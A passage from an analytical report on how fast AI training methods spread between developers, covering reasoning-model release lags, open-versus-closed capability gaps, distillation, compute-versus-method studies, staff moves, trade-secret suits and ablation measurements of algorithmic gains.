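OpenAI released o1-preview ten months later, on 12 September 2024. The table shows some of the reasoning models that followed, with release dates from Epoch AI. Some developers had shown experimental versions earlier, so these intervals are upper limits on the time they took to respond.

| Model | Developer | Release | Days after o1-preview |
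|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 194 |

OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), named large-scale reinforcement learning as the training method. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quotes OpenAI's finding that performance kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think. Rivals therefore knew from the announcement that the approach worked and was worth devoting computing power to.

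Rivals did not learn how the training worked. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that OpenAI had published little about it. Observers guessed that OpenAI had used human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning, building on one of its 2023 papers about training models on the reasoning process. That guess might have misled a rival, since DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps while developing R1, without success.

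DeepSeek had published its own algorithm, GRPO, seven months before o1-preview, so it did not need OpenAI's. The 130 days from o1-preview to R1 may therefore show how quickly a company already working on the problem could finish once it knew a solution existed. They are a poor measure of how long it takes to copy a reasoning model from scratch.

The R1 paper then made a recipe public. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet 35 days after R1, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro 64 days after it. Both companies had probably done much of the work before R1 came out, because these intervals are so short. But post-training can move quickly, and neither company has said how much it took from DeepSeek.

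Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) repeats a word-of-mouth report that Anthropic had its own working version of o1 within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If this is true, most of the 165 days between that announcement and the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet went into scaling up, testing and preparing a product. Hearsay about one company is weak evidence, but it shows that measuring a lag by release dates could overstate it by months.

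The announcement of a method and its publication are easier to separate in protein research. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in late 2020 but did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021. On the same day, an academic team published RoseTTAFold, a similar system. The team had known the broad outline of DeepMind's design but not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it.

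RoseTTAFold, an academic copy of AlphaFold 2, took about seven months. It scored 80.3% on a measure of how closely predicted structures matched real ones, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. The details the academics lacked may account for some of the difference, although they also used about half as much computation. Knowing that AlphaFold 2's accuracy was possible, and roughly how it was achieved, was enough for a small team to get most of the way there.

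### Measuring the gap between open and closed models

Measuring the gap between open and closed models requires a common scale, such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For a given date, researchers find the best open model available and look back to when the best closed model was at about the same level. If the best open model on 1 June is as good as the best closed model was on 1 February, the gap is four months.

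In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open models had lagged the state of the art by an average of about three months since January 2023 (3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3). In May 2026, its *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* reported an average of four months since January 2026. This is weak evidence that the gap had grown, because four months is well within the earlier interval and Epoch AI had changed its method from averaging across levels of capability to averaging across days.

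The estimated gap depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the closed model is not significantly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. By this rule, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. Requiring the open model to have the higher score would increase the May 2026 estimate from four months to six.

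Other organisations have since measured the gap in different ways. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on hacking tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate gaps for cybersecurity and for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. The most recent figure, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

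| Source | Open models | Tasks | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3.5 |
| AISI | January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6–10 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 6 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
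| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | General | 3 |

The CAISI figure is the time between the two models' releases, and the others are published estimates. Together they put open models three to ten months behind, depending on the task and the test.

The choice of benchmarks could bias the estimates in either direction. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, compared with 4 to 6 on public ones. Epoch AI suggests that open developers may tune their models more aggressively to public tests, which would make the gap look too small. But to keep their questions secret, people who run private tests often use open models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower the models' scores and make the gap look too large.

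*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of benchmarks to compare models over several years, because each benchmark suits models from a particular period. If every recent model passes an old test, that test can't measure the gaps between them.

### Why a capability gap is not a method lag

The capability gap between two models can differ widely from the method lag. In a hypothetical case, a closed company releases a model in January that uses a new method. An open developer starts using the method in March, but has a tenth of the computing power and does not match the January model until July. The capability gap is six months and the method lag is two. A second open developer trains its model on the closed model's answers and matches it in March without learning the method. Its capability gap is two months, and it has no method lag to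 measure.

The second developer in this example used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. (Strictly, the term means training on the probabilities the original model gives to every possible output, but people now use it more loosely.) DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models using about 800,000 examples. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a maths contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9%, so a small model can learn only a limited amount this way.

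Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from Claude, a practice known as distillation. MiniMax alone allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might amount to 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI thinks distillation could give a developer several-fold savings in computation, though it describes the evidence as patchy. When open developers use distillation, the capability gap between open and closed models will tend to be shorter than the time open developers take to learn the closed companies' methods.

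Differences in computing power have the opposite effect. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Even if a smaller company learned every method in a new closed model on the day of its release, it would still have to train its own model, which might take three months, almost the whole gap in Epoch AI's general index. A gap of three or four months is therefore compatible both with a method lag of zero and with open developers never learning some methods.

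Methods also spread in both directions between open and closed developers. Closed companies read open developers' papers and can apply what they learn with far more computing power. If a closed company adopts a method from DeepSeek within weeks and improves its next model, the capability gap grows because the method spread quickly.

Release timing adds more noise. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure. By 3 December it was 93 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, even if nobody's methods change. In mid-2024 the gap in Epoch AI's index fell to zero when Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini.

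All these studies also use public release dates. A closed company may have had a model months before releasing it, and may not release its best model at all. In either case, the real gap in capability is larger than the published one.

### Computing power and secret methods in 809 models

If secret methods explained most of the closed companies' lead, their missing adoption dates would be a serious gap in the evidence. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of such methods from that of computing power. The researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they had an estimate of its training computation and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted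 this formula:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(computation) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score y is log(y / (1 − y)), which is 0 for a score of 50% and 1.39 for 80%. The period effect captures improvements that developers shared over time, including published methods. The company effect captures what the researchers call a developer's "secret sauce", its consistent advantage over others that use the same amount of computation. The remainder is specific to each model.

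Raising 10 to the power of an effect divided by 0.79 gives the equivalent multiple of computation. The period effect for models from late 2024 and early 2025 was 0.69, so matching one of those models two years earlier would have taken about 7.5 times as much computation (10 to the power of 0.69/0.79).

Training computation explained 80 to 90% of the performance of the top models. It grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best in the last. This growth added 2.9 to the log-odds, compared with 0.7 from shared progress and 0.3 from company effects. Together these come to 3.9, but the actual increase was 2.5 because GPT-4.5 did worse than the formula predicted for its size.

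Secret methods mattered more for smaller models. Some developers reached the same score as others with as little as 1/61 of the computation. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used computation 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th. The main developers' smallest model to reach a modest score needed 1/50 as much computation at the end of the period as at the start. Shared progress and company advantages contributed about equally to this reduction.

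These results suggest that a developer who learned all of a frontier company's secrets but could not afford its training runs would probably remain behind. They also suggest that published methods are only part of what makes smaller models more efficient. Mertens and colleagues conclude that technology may spread between companies more slowly than people often assume.

But the study's estimates are least certain for the companies with the most to keep secret. OpenAI's estimated advantage over small developers was equivalent to about ten times the computation, but the standard error was nearly as large as the effect, so the data are consistent with no advantage. The same was true of Anthropic and xAI. For 16 closed models, the researchers had to rely on one website's estimates of size and training data. When they excluded those models, computation was still the main driver of frontier progress,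 but the exclusion also removed much of the closed frontier.

The percentages also do not fully separate the effects of computation from those of methods. A more efficient number format, or better software for dividing work among chips, lets a company do more calculations for the same money, and the formula counts the resulting gain as computation. A company effect can come from good data or distillation as well as from a secret training method. A method that every model in the sample used, such as the transformer, cannot explain any of the differences between them.

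The main analysis also excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because the researchers had no data on how much computation these models used while answering. The 80 to 90% figure therefore leaves out OpenAI's training method for o1, one of the clearest recent examples of a secret method that improved a frontier system. When the researchers added the ten models, they attributed less of frontier progress to training computation, though it remained the largest factor.

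## Evidence from insiders and staff moves

Employees of a closed AI company know which methods it uses and roughly when it adopted them. Researchers can ask them, or track those who change employers and check whether their methods appear at the new company. Economists have done both in other industries, and their results give some idea of how fast unpublished methods spread.

### Surveys of companies

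In 1985 Mansfield, the economist who had studied how innovations spread through the coal and steel industries, published what seems to have been the first systematic study of how fast technical information reaches rivals, using data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and details of how it worked generally leaked out within about a year. The two periods probably start at different points, since a firm decides to develop a product well before there are any details to leak.

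Both figures are more relevant to rediscovery time than to adoption lag, since rivals may hear about a method that a company keeps secret. They don't measure adoption lag, because a rival can know how a product works and never copy it. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey with AI companies.

A later survey, *Academic research and industrial innovation* (Mansfield, 1991), asked research executives at 76 large American manufacturers about products and processes that their firms had introduced between 1975 and 1985. The executives judged that about 11% of the products and 9% of the processes would have come at least a year later, or not at all, without academic research from the previous 15 years. For these innovations, the average time from the academic finding to the first commercial use was about seven years.

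This figure includes the time it took to develop a product, and covers only innovations that reached the market. The 15-year limit also excluded any longer lags, although Mansfield cites an older study without that limit that found almost the same average, 7.2 years. Larger firms were slower. Outside the metals industry, the fitted equation was

average lag in years = 5.72 + 0.38 × annual sales in billions of dollars

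This gives 6.1 years for a firm with sales of $1 billion and 9.5 years for one with sales of $10 billion, though the full equation explained only 30% of the variation between firms.

The executives also estimated how long their firms would have waited without the academic research. Their average answer was at least nine years, compared with Cottier's estimate of six months for rediscovering GPT-3 or its scaling laws. But the nine years apply only to the roughly one tenth of innovations that the executives had said depended on academic work. They said another 8% of products had received very substantial help from it, and they reported neither dependence nor such help for the remaining four fifths. An average over all new products would therefore be far lower.

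### Engineers who trade know-how

Some leaks are deliberate. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, Eric von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at 11 American minimills, which make steel from scrap rather than ore. At ten of them, staff routinely shared proprietary know-how with people at other firms, sometimes direct competitors.

The trade worked through personal contacts. An engineer with a problem would phone an acquaintance at another firm. The acquaintance refused if the answer was vital to their own firm's competitive position, but helped if it was merely useful, expecting a favour in return some day. Some firms trained competitors' workers for free. The one firm that did not trade, Quanex, was in the sample only because other firms had named it as unusual.

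One minimill kept a minor rolling technique to itself for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton because no other minimill could make a certain shape. It lost this advantage when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated its sales department.

If AI researchers trade on similar terms, useful tricks will spread between companies within days, while the methods that give a company its biggest lead will spread much more slowly. An average leak time would hide this difference. Von Hippel also found that trading was common among aerospace firms but rare or absent among makers of powdered metals, so we can't assume the steel result applies to AI.

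### The Redwood estimate

The closest thing to such a survey for AI is an informal estimate from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a May 2026 post by Buck and Anders, compares two hypothetical ways for Buck, an outside researcher with many industry contacts, to get more information. Buck could either learn immediately everything Buck would otherwise learn over the next n months, or take a job at a frontier AI company with an employee's normal access to its private information. Buck guesses that the two would be equally helpful for making AI go well if n were about 2.5.

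Buck also asked some staff at AI companies the question, and their median view was similar. The post doesn't include how many people answered or how much their answers varied, and Buck would like someone to do a proper survey.

The 2.5-month figure is a judgement about how useful information is, which can be very different from how long it stays secret. Buck and Anders think the most important private information concerns how companies train models to behave well and prevent misuse, and they rank algorithms and model architecture last. Suppose a company kept a faster optimizer secret for two years but published each new alignment technique after a month. The optimizer would barely affect Buck's answer, even though a study of adoption would record a 24-month delay.

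The estimate also reflects Buck's existing access to rumours and company researchers, and an outsider without these contacts would presumably need a better crystal ball. The crystal ball covers the whole industry, while an employee mostly learns one company's secrets. The estimate doesn't measure adoption lag directly, because it concerns how information leaves AI companies rather than how published information enters them.

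The post's specific cases are more useful for measuring lags. Buck and Anders report that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before its release, so for any method used in pretraining, a lag measured to the release date would be at least that much too long. They also say they heard that OpenAI, while keeping quiet about the training method behind o1, wrongly assumed that other companies already knew it. If so, even insiders at a frontier company can misjudge what their rivals know, which is a reason to be careful with surveys like Mansfield's.

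Buck and Anders know of little information that the frontier companies have in common but the public lacks. There should be much more of it if secrets passed quickly between companies but not to outsiders. So either most secrets stay within one company, or they reach the public at about the same time as they reach competitors. However, Buck and Anders are outside the companies, so they would not have heard about a secret that several companies kept well.

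### Chinchilla before its publication

According to Buck and Anders, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance model size against training data, before DeepMind published them in 2022.

If either company planned a training run around the laws before DeepMind published its paper, that company's adoption lag was negative. The post says that people there knew the laws, but not when they learned them or whether they had used them in a large training run. It also doesn't say whether the companies worked out the laws themselves or heard about them from someone at DeepMind.

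A study based on documents would probably get such a case badly wrong. Suppose that a company found the laws six months before DeepMind's paper and immediately used them to plan its next model. It released the model a year after the paper and cited DeepMind in the technical report. The documents would show a lag of 12 months, when the true figure was minus six. An analyst might then conclude that the paper had helped this company build a better model, when it had only confirmed what the company's staff already knew. (The paper could still have helped other developers who had not found the laws.)

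Nobody knows how common such cases are. Buck and Anders name only a few important algorithmic secrets and suspect that companies now have fewer of them.

### Why methods leak through people

Methods are easier to steal than a model's weights, because stealing weights means copying an enormous file. The research organisation RAND examined the theft of methods in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts in AI research and security.

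The report identifies several properties that affect how easily a method leaks. One is size. A person can explain a new prompt format in a few sentences, but a custom training pipeline may need tens of thousands of lines of code. Another is access, since many engineers have to know a technique before a company can use it, and each of them could pass it on. Methods also exist in code, slides, chat messages and people's memories, so the idea behind a method can still leak even if the company locks down its code.

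Even a very valuable method can be simple enough to steal easily. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the transformer's attention mechanism, which is so compact that it could leak through a chat at a party.

The team listed 44 ways an attacker could obtain a company's methods, and the experts rated how feasible each would be for attackers of different abilities. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit former employees. In the workshop, they treated leaks through people, including careless remarks at conferences and social events, as the most serious type of threat. These are opinions about what could happen, and the report has no data on how often such leaks happen or how long they take.

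The size of an idea also affects whether it needs staff moves to spread. People can pass on a compact idea in conversation without changing jobs, but a complicated one may need somebody who has already made it work. Muon's central idea, for example, fits in a blog post, but using it at scale took substantial engineering. Hiring someone who has done that engineering might therefore shorten the lag even for a published method.

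How long a method stays valuable depends partly on when somebody else finds it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. The short-lived ones would be very hard to study through hiring, because a competitor could rediscover them before a new employee started work.

### Using staff moves to measure adoption

A study of staff moves would start with a list of methods, their publication dates and the people who developed them. The researcher would record when any of those people joined another AI company and when that company first used their method. The researcher would also record when similar companies that had hired none of the developers first used it. Without this comparison, a method that was spreading everywhere would appear to have spread because its developers changed jobs.

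Suppose that a study found the following shares of companies using a set of methods, with the same dates for both groups.

| Companies | Before the hire | A year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired a developer of the method | 20% | 60% | +40 points |
| Hired none | 10% | 35% | +25 points |

A year after the hire, use was 25 percentage points higher among companies that hired a developer than among those that didn't. The hiring companies were already ten points ahead before the hire, and use was rising in both groups. Subtracting the other companies' increase from the hiring companies' increase gives an effect of 15 points, which economists call a difference-in-differences estimate.

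Comparisons of adoption lags also need to account for when each company hired an inventor. If a company adopts a method in March and hires one of the method's inventors in June, an analyst who sorts companies by whether they ever hired an inventor would count this as a fast adoption by a hiring company, even though the hire came too late to have caused it. The analyst can avoid this error by treating each company as a non-hirer until the inventor arrives and as a hirer afterwards.

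### What patents show about moving inventors

Economists have done similar studies with patents, which list inventors and their employers and cite earlier inventions. *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) linked job moves by semiconductor engineers to the spread of ideas between firms in the same area. The effect was concentrated in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley, where many frontier AI companies are now based or have offices.

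Many early studies compared citations only after an inventor had changed employers. But the hiring company may have been citing the inventor's work for years and would have continued without the hire. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010) addressed this by also examining citations from before the move.

Singh and Agrawal took nearly 4,000 American patents, applied for from 1981 to 1990, whose inventors later changed firms. They matched each one with a patent from the same year and technical field whose inventor had stayed at the same firm, and counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent in each year. The hiring firm cited the future employee's patents more often than the matched ones even before the move. After allowing for this, they estimated that hiring an inventor increased the firm's use of that person's earlier inventions by about 202%. Citations were still rare,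 at about four a year for every 100 of the recruits' patents.

Almost half of the increase came from recruits citing their own earlier patents at their new firm. Inventors there who had not worked with the recruits accounted for only a third. Singh and Agrawal had expected the recruit's share to shrink as colleagues learned the ideas, but it hardly shrank. An AI company might similarly adopt a method mainly because the method's inventor keeps using it, and drop it when the inventor leaves.

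The study can't show how many months it takes for a method to reach a new employer. A patent shows only where an inventor worked when the firm applied for it, so the move could have happened at any time between two applications. The researchers dropped about 30% of moves because this window was longer than four years. For the rest, they used a date near the middle of the window, which could be off by up to two years. An error of that size would exceed most of the adoption lags known for AI.

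Knowledge can also flow back to the former employer. *Should auld acquaintance be forgot* (Corredoira and Rosenkopf, 2010) studied this effect by tracing moves between semiconductor firms. Researchers who leave one AI company for another often keep friends at the old one, and they may discuss work with them. A study that looked only for methods arriving at the new employer would miss this.

### Moves between AI companies

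There is now plenty of data on where AI researchers work. SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to compare several leading companies. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. Of employees hired at least two years earlier, 80% at Anthropic stayed through their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

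A ratio of eight to one could mean eight people and one, or 800 and 100, and SignalFire doesn't give the counts. Part of the imbalance was to be expected, since Anthropic was a growing startup and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff. People write their own LinkedIn profiles, and the dates on them may be wrong.

More recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that analysed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that 25% of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind was still gaining staff, but the number of people it hired for each one who left had fallen from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about two. Zeki also found that 19.2% of leavers specialised in language or multimodal models, compared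 with 15.6% of new arrivals.

At least 60% of the people leaving DeepMind joined three of its main competitors. This gives methods many chances to spread, but it makes the effect of hiring harder to measure, because hardly any frontier company has hired nobody from DeepMind and could serve as a comparison. A study would have to track the moves of people who developed particular methods, and there may be only one or two moves for each method. Singh and Agrawal had thousands of patents, while a study of ten frontier companies and 20 methods would have at most 200 company-method pairs, many of them without a known adoption date.

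The best-known staff moves would be of little help in measuring how quickly published methods spread. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google for OpenAI. OpenAI had been using the transformer since GPT-1, so his move can't have brought it the method. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, went from DeepMind to Anthropic in the same week, and two more AlphaFold researchers soon followed. According to Nolan, 13 of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 authors have now left DeepMind. Their method has been public since 2021, so they could bring a new employer mostly experience and anything DeepMind did not publish.

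A dataset that records only researchers' employers could wrongly attribute a method's spread to staff moves. For example, Thinking Machines Lab published a blog post about on-policy distillation in October 2025. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that several of the startup's researchers were leaving, at least one of them for OpenAI. If OpenAI later disclosed that it used on-policy distillation, the dataset would count this as a case of a method moving with staff. But the researchers who moved may never have worked on it, and OpenAI could have learned it from the public post. DeepSeek credited the post in its V4 report and is not known to have hired anyone from Thinking Machines.

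No published study appears to have tracked particular methods through staff moves between frontier AI companies. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It uses a database of about 535 million job records to map how AI workers moved between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. It scores each firm on how central it was in this network, giving more weight to links with other central firms. A firm whose score rose by one standard deviation was worth about 2.3% more the following year, after allowing for the size of its AI workforce and other characteristics.

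This suggests that companies may gain something from where their recruits come from, as well as from how many they hire, but it doesn't show what they gain. A company's value can rise because its new employees brought valuable techniques, or because investors like to see it hiring from Google. An improvement in the company's prospects could also attract both investors and researchers.

*AI Spillover is Different* (2025) studied productivity by linking American firms in a similar way. It counted two firms as connected if one had hired at least one AI worker from the other in the past five years. That window would be far too wide for a study of methods, because most documented adoption lags for AI are much shorter. Both papers also identified AI workers by keywords in job titles and descriptions, and we can't tell which optimizer somebody worked on from a word such as "learning".

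### Trade-secret lawsuits

Lawsuits could provide adoption dates, which hiring data lack, because a company that accuses a competitor of theft has to say what was taken and when. No public case has provided one so far.

In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code related to its chatbot Grok, when they left for jobs there. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed the first version of the case in February 2026 and ended the case on 15 June. She ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI had induced an xAI engineer to take secrets, or that the engineer had disclosed any in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had still not plausibly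 alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information.

The ruling means that xAI could not connect the departures to anything OpenAI did, even though it knew who had left and what they had worked on. Know-how may still have moved between the companies, but an outside researcher would face the same problem in tracing it, with less information than xAI had.

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026 over hardware secrets. According to PPC Land, one of the two former Apple employees named in the complaint had left Apple in January 2026. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. Apple alleges that OpenAI used internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. If information can leak during a job interview, a new employee's start date is too late a point from which to measure how quickly it spreads,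 and a company could also learn from candidates it never hires.

Companies also have an incentive to sue over documents and code, which leave records and which the law treats differently from employees' experience. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley says that hiring hundreds of a competitor's employees is legal in California, but that using confidential documents they took with them would be a problem. Lawsuits will therefore miss most of the knowledge that leaves in researchers' heads, the route that worried RAND's experts most.

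### Whether hiring follows interest

The main objection to using staff moves as evidence is that a company may hire a method's inventor because it has already decided to use the method. In that case, the company might have adopted the method just as quickly without the hire.

This problem appears in the patent data, where the hiring firms were already citing their future employees more than expected. Singh and Agrawal's method removes differences in interest that stay constant over time, but not sudden changes. If a firm decided in 1988 to enter a new field, hired an expert in 1989 and began citing the expert's patents in 1990, the method would attribute the entire increase to the hire. A stricter matching procedure that accounted for earlier citations and the inventor's career gave similar results, but the researchers acknowledge that proving cause and effect would require something close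 to random assignment of inventors to firms.

The reasons people give for leaving AI companies are of some use as evidence. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan about better pay elsewhere, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale and the attraction of shares in companies about to go public. These reasons have little to do with any particular method, but they explain only why people left, not why their new employers hired them.

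A better test would look at researchers who had developed several methods. If a company hired someone for their work on optimizers and also adopted their little-known data-filtering technique sooner than similar companies did, the new employee probably brought it. If the company adopted only the optimizer, it may have wanted it already. Another test could study researchers who chose between offers from two companies. Because both companies wanted the same person, a later difference in the methods they adopted would be easier to attribute to the hire. AI companies have this information, but outsiders generally don't.

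A researcher who only wants to know when a company adopted a method doesn't need to know whether a hire caused the adoption, but a researcher estimating what publication adds does. Hiring the inventor of a secret method should have a large effect on its adoption, because the new employer may have no other way to learn it. If hiring the inventor of a published method had nearly as large an effect, that would suggest the paper left out much of what a company needs to make the method work.

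## Controlled tests of what published methods are worth

An adoption lag matters more when the method is more useful. A developer that takes two years to adopt a method that saves 1% of its computation loses almost nothing by waiting. Researchers can estimate how much a published method helps by training models with and without it, which doesn't require any company to disclose what it uses.

### Measuring a method in units of computation

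The usual measure is compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much computation a developer would need to get the same result without the method:

gain = computation without the method / computation with the method

Suppose training a model to a certain error rate takes 10²² calculations, and a new optimizer reduces that to 5 × 10²¹, a gain of 2. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) defines effective compute as the actual training computation multiplied by gains like this one. A developer that uses the new optimizer and runs 10²² calculations therefore has an effective compute of 2 × 10²².

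A gain can also be expressed as the time a developer would need to match it by increasing computation alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in training computation for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year. At that rate, matching a 2× gain takes about five months (log 2 / log 5 = 0.43 years), a 10× gain about 17 months, and a 1.1× gain about three weeks. A developer that goes without a 1.1× method for a year is therefore only about three weeks behind where it would have been at any point in that year.

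### Removing one innovation at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the gains from several innovations that most language models now use. They trained a small modern transformer, replaced one component with an older version, and recorded how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same error. The components they tested were the activation function (which transforms each neuron's output), the representation of word order, the normalisation, the optimizer, and the schedule for changing the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

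Most of these changes gave a gain of less than 2×, and the common learning-rate schedules hardly differed. The team also compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the older design that transformers replaced. At this small scale, all the changes together gave a gain of 7.9×. Multiplying their separate gains predicts 21.7×, so multiplying the speed-ups claimed in separate papers will probably overestimate the total.

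The researchers then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and about 20 million for the LSTMs. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9× to 29× as they lowered the target error. Their fitted curves imply that this advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in computation. If the curves hold at the computation typical of notable models in 2023, switching to an early transformer would give a gain of 352×. The newer components gave about the same gain at every size.

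The benefit of the Chinchilla scaling laws also grows with scale. Following earlier scaling laws meant putting too much of a growing budget into larger models and too little into more data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated, without training any models, that the correction was worth 3.7× at 2023 scale, assuming that developers had followed the earlier laws. All other innovations together were worth 2.6×. The total is about 3,360×, and the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

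The small gains are better established than the large ones, because the 352× figure comes from extrapolating the curves to at least 10,000 times the computation any experiment used. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485× to 35,860×, though the same two changes would still account for most of it.

Compute-equivalent gain also misses some reasons developers adopt methods. FlashAttention, for example, saves time without reducing the number of calculations, so it has no gain by this measure. Other methods keep long training runs from breaking down, and a developer may be unable to train a large model without them.

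In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had already distinguished methods that help at any scale from those that help mainly at large scale, to find out whether restricting a country's access to chips would stop its AI progress. In training tests at two small model sizes, the methods they had classed as independent of scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5×. The methods they had classed as dependent on scale made the smaller model worse and had little net effect on the larger one.

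Their estimates for large models are less reliable because they come from published results. Their figure of about 7× for the gain from mixture-of-experts designs comes from a paper that introduced one such design, while Gundlach and colleagues use 2×. Both studies suggest that the same publication can be worth far more to a company with a large computing budget than to a university group, and that a developer who tests a useful method only on small models could wrongly reject it.

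### A re-test of published optimizers

The gains from new optimizers, by contrast, tend to shrink as models grow. Many papers claim that a new optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, but most developers kept using AdamW for years. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of the alternatives against AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

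For each optimizer, the team adjusted one setting at a time until no further change helped. They then calculated how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same error. The table compares some of the claims with the results.

| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up | Measured, up to 0.5 billion parameters | Measured, 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2× | About 1.3× | About 1.1× |
| Soap | 1.4× | About 1.3× | About 1.1× |
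| Mars | 2× | Under 1.2× on average for its type | Not tested |
| Cautious AdamW | 2× | Under 1.2× on average for its type | Not tested |
| Sophia | 2× | No significant speed-up | Not tested |

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in any of the main tests. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the difference between this result and earlier claims to poorly tuned baselines. Several earlier papers had run AdamW with settings from GPT-3, and changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. A new optimizer with well-chosen settings could therefore have appeared twice as fast as AdamW without being any better.

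At 1.2 billion parameters, the remaining 1.1× speed-up did not improve benchmark scores. AdamW averaged 67.15 and Muon 66.98. The team predicted from fitted curves that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, at least with a standard amount of data.

That prediction is hard to reconcile with Moonshot's and DeepSeek's decisions to use Muon for far larger models. Batch size, the amount of data a model processes before each update, may explain the discrepancy. A separate study by Semenov and colleagues ranked Mars above Muon, and Wen and colleagues think this was largely because that study used smaller batches. Large batches were also Xiaomi's reason for switching to Muon, so Muon may be worth more in frontier training than in the re-test. But adoption shows only that a company expected Muon to help, not how much it helped.

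### Why developers wait or decline

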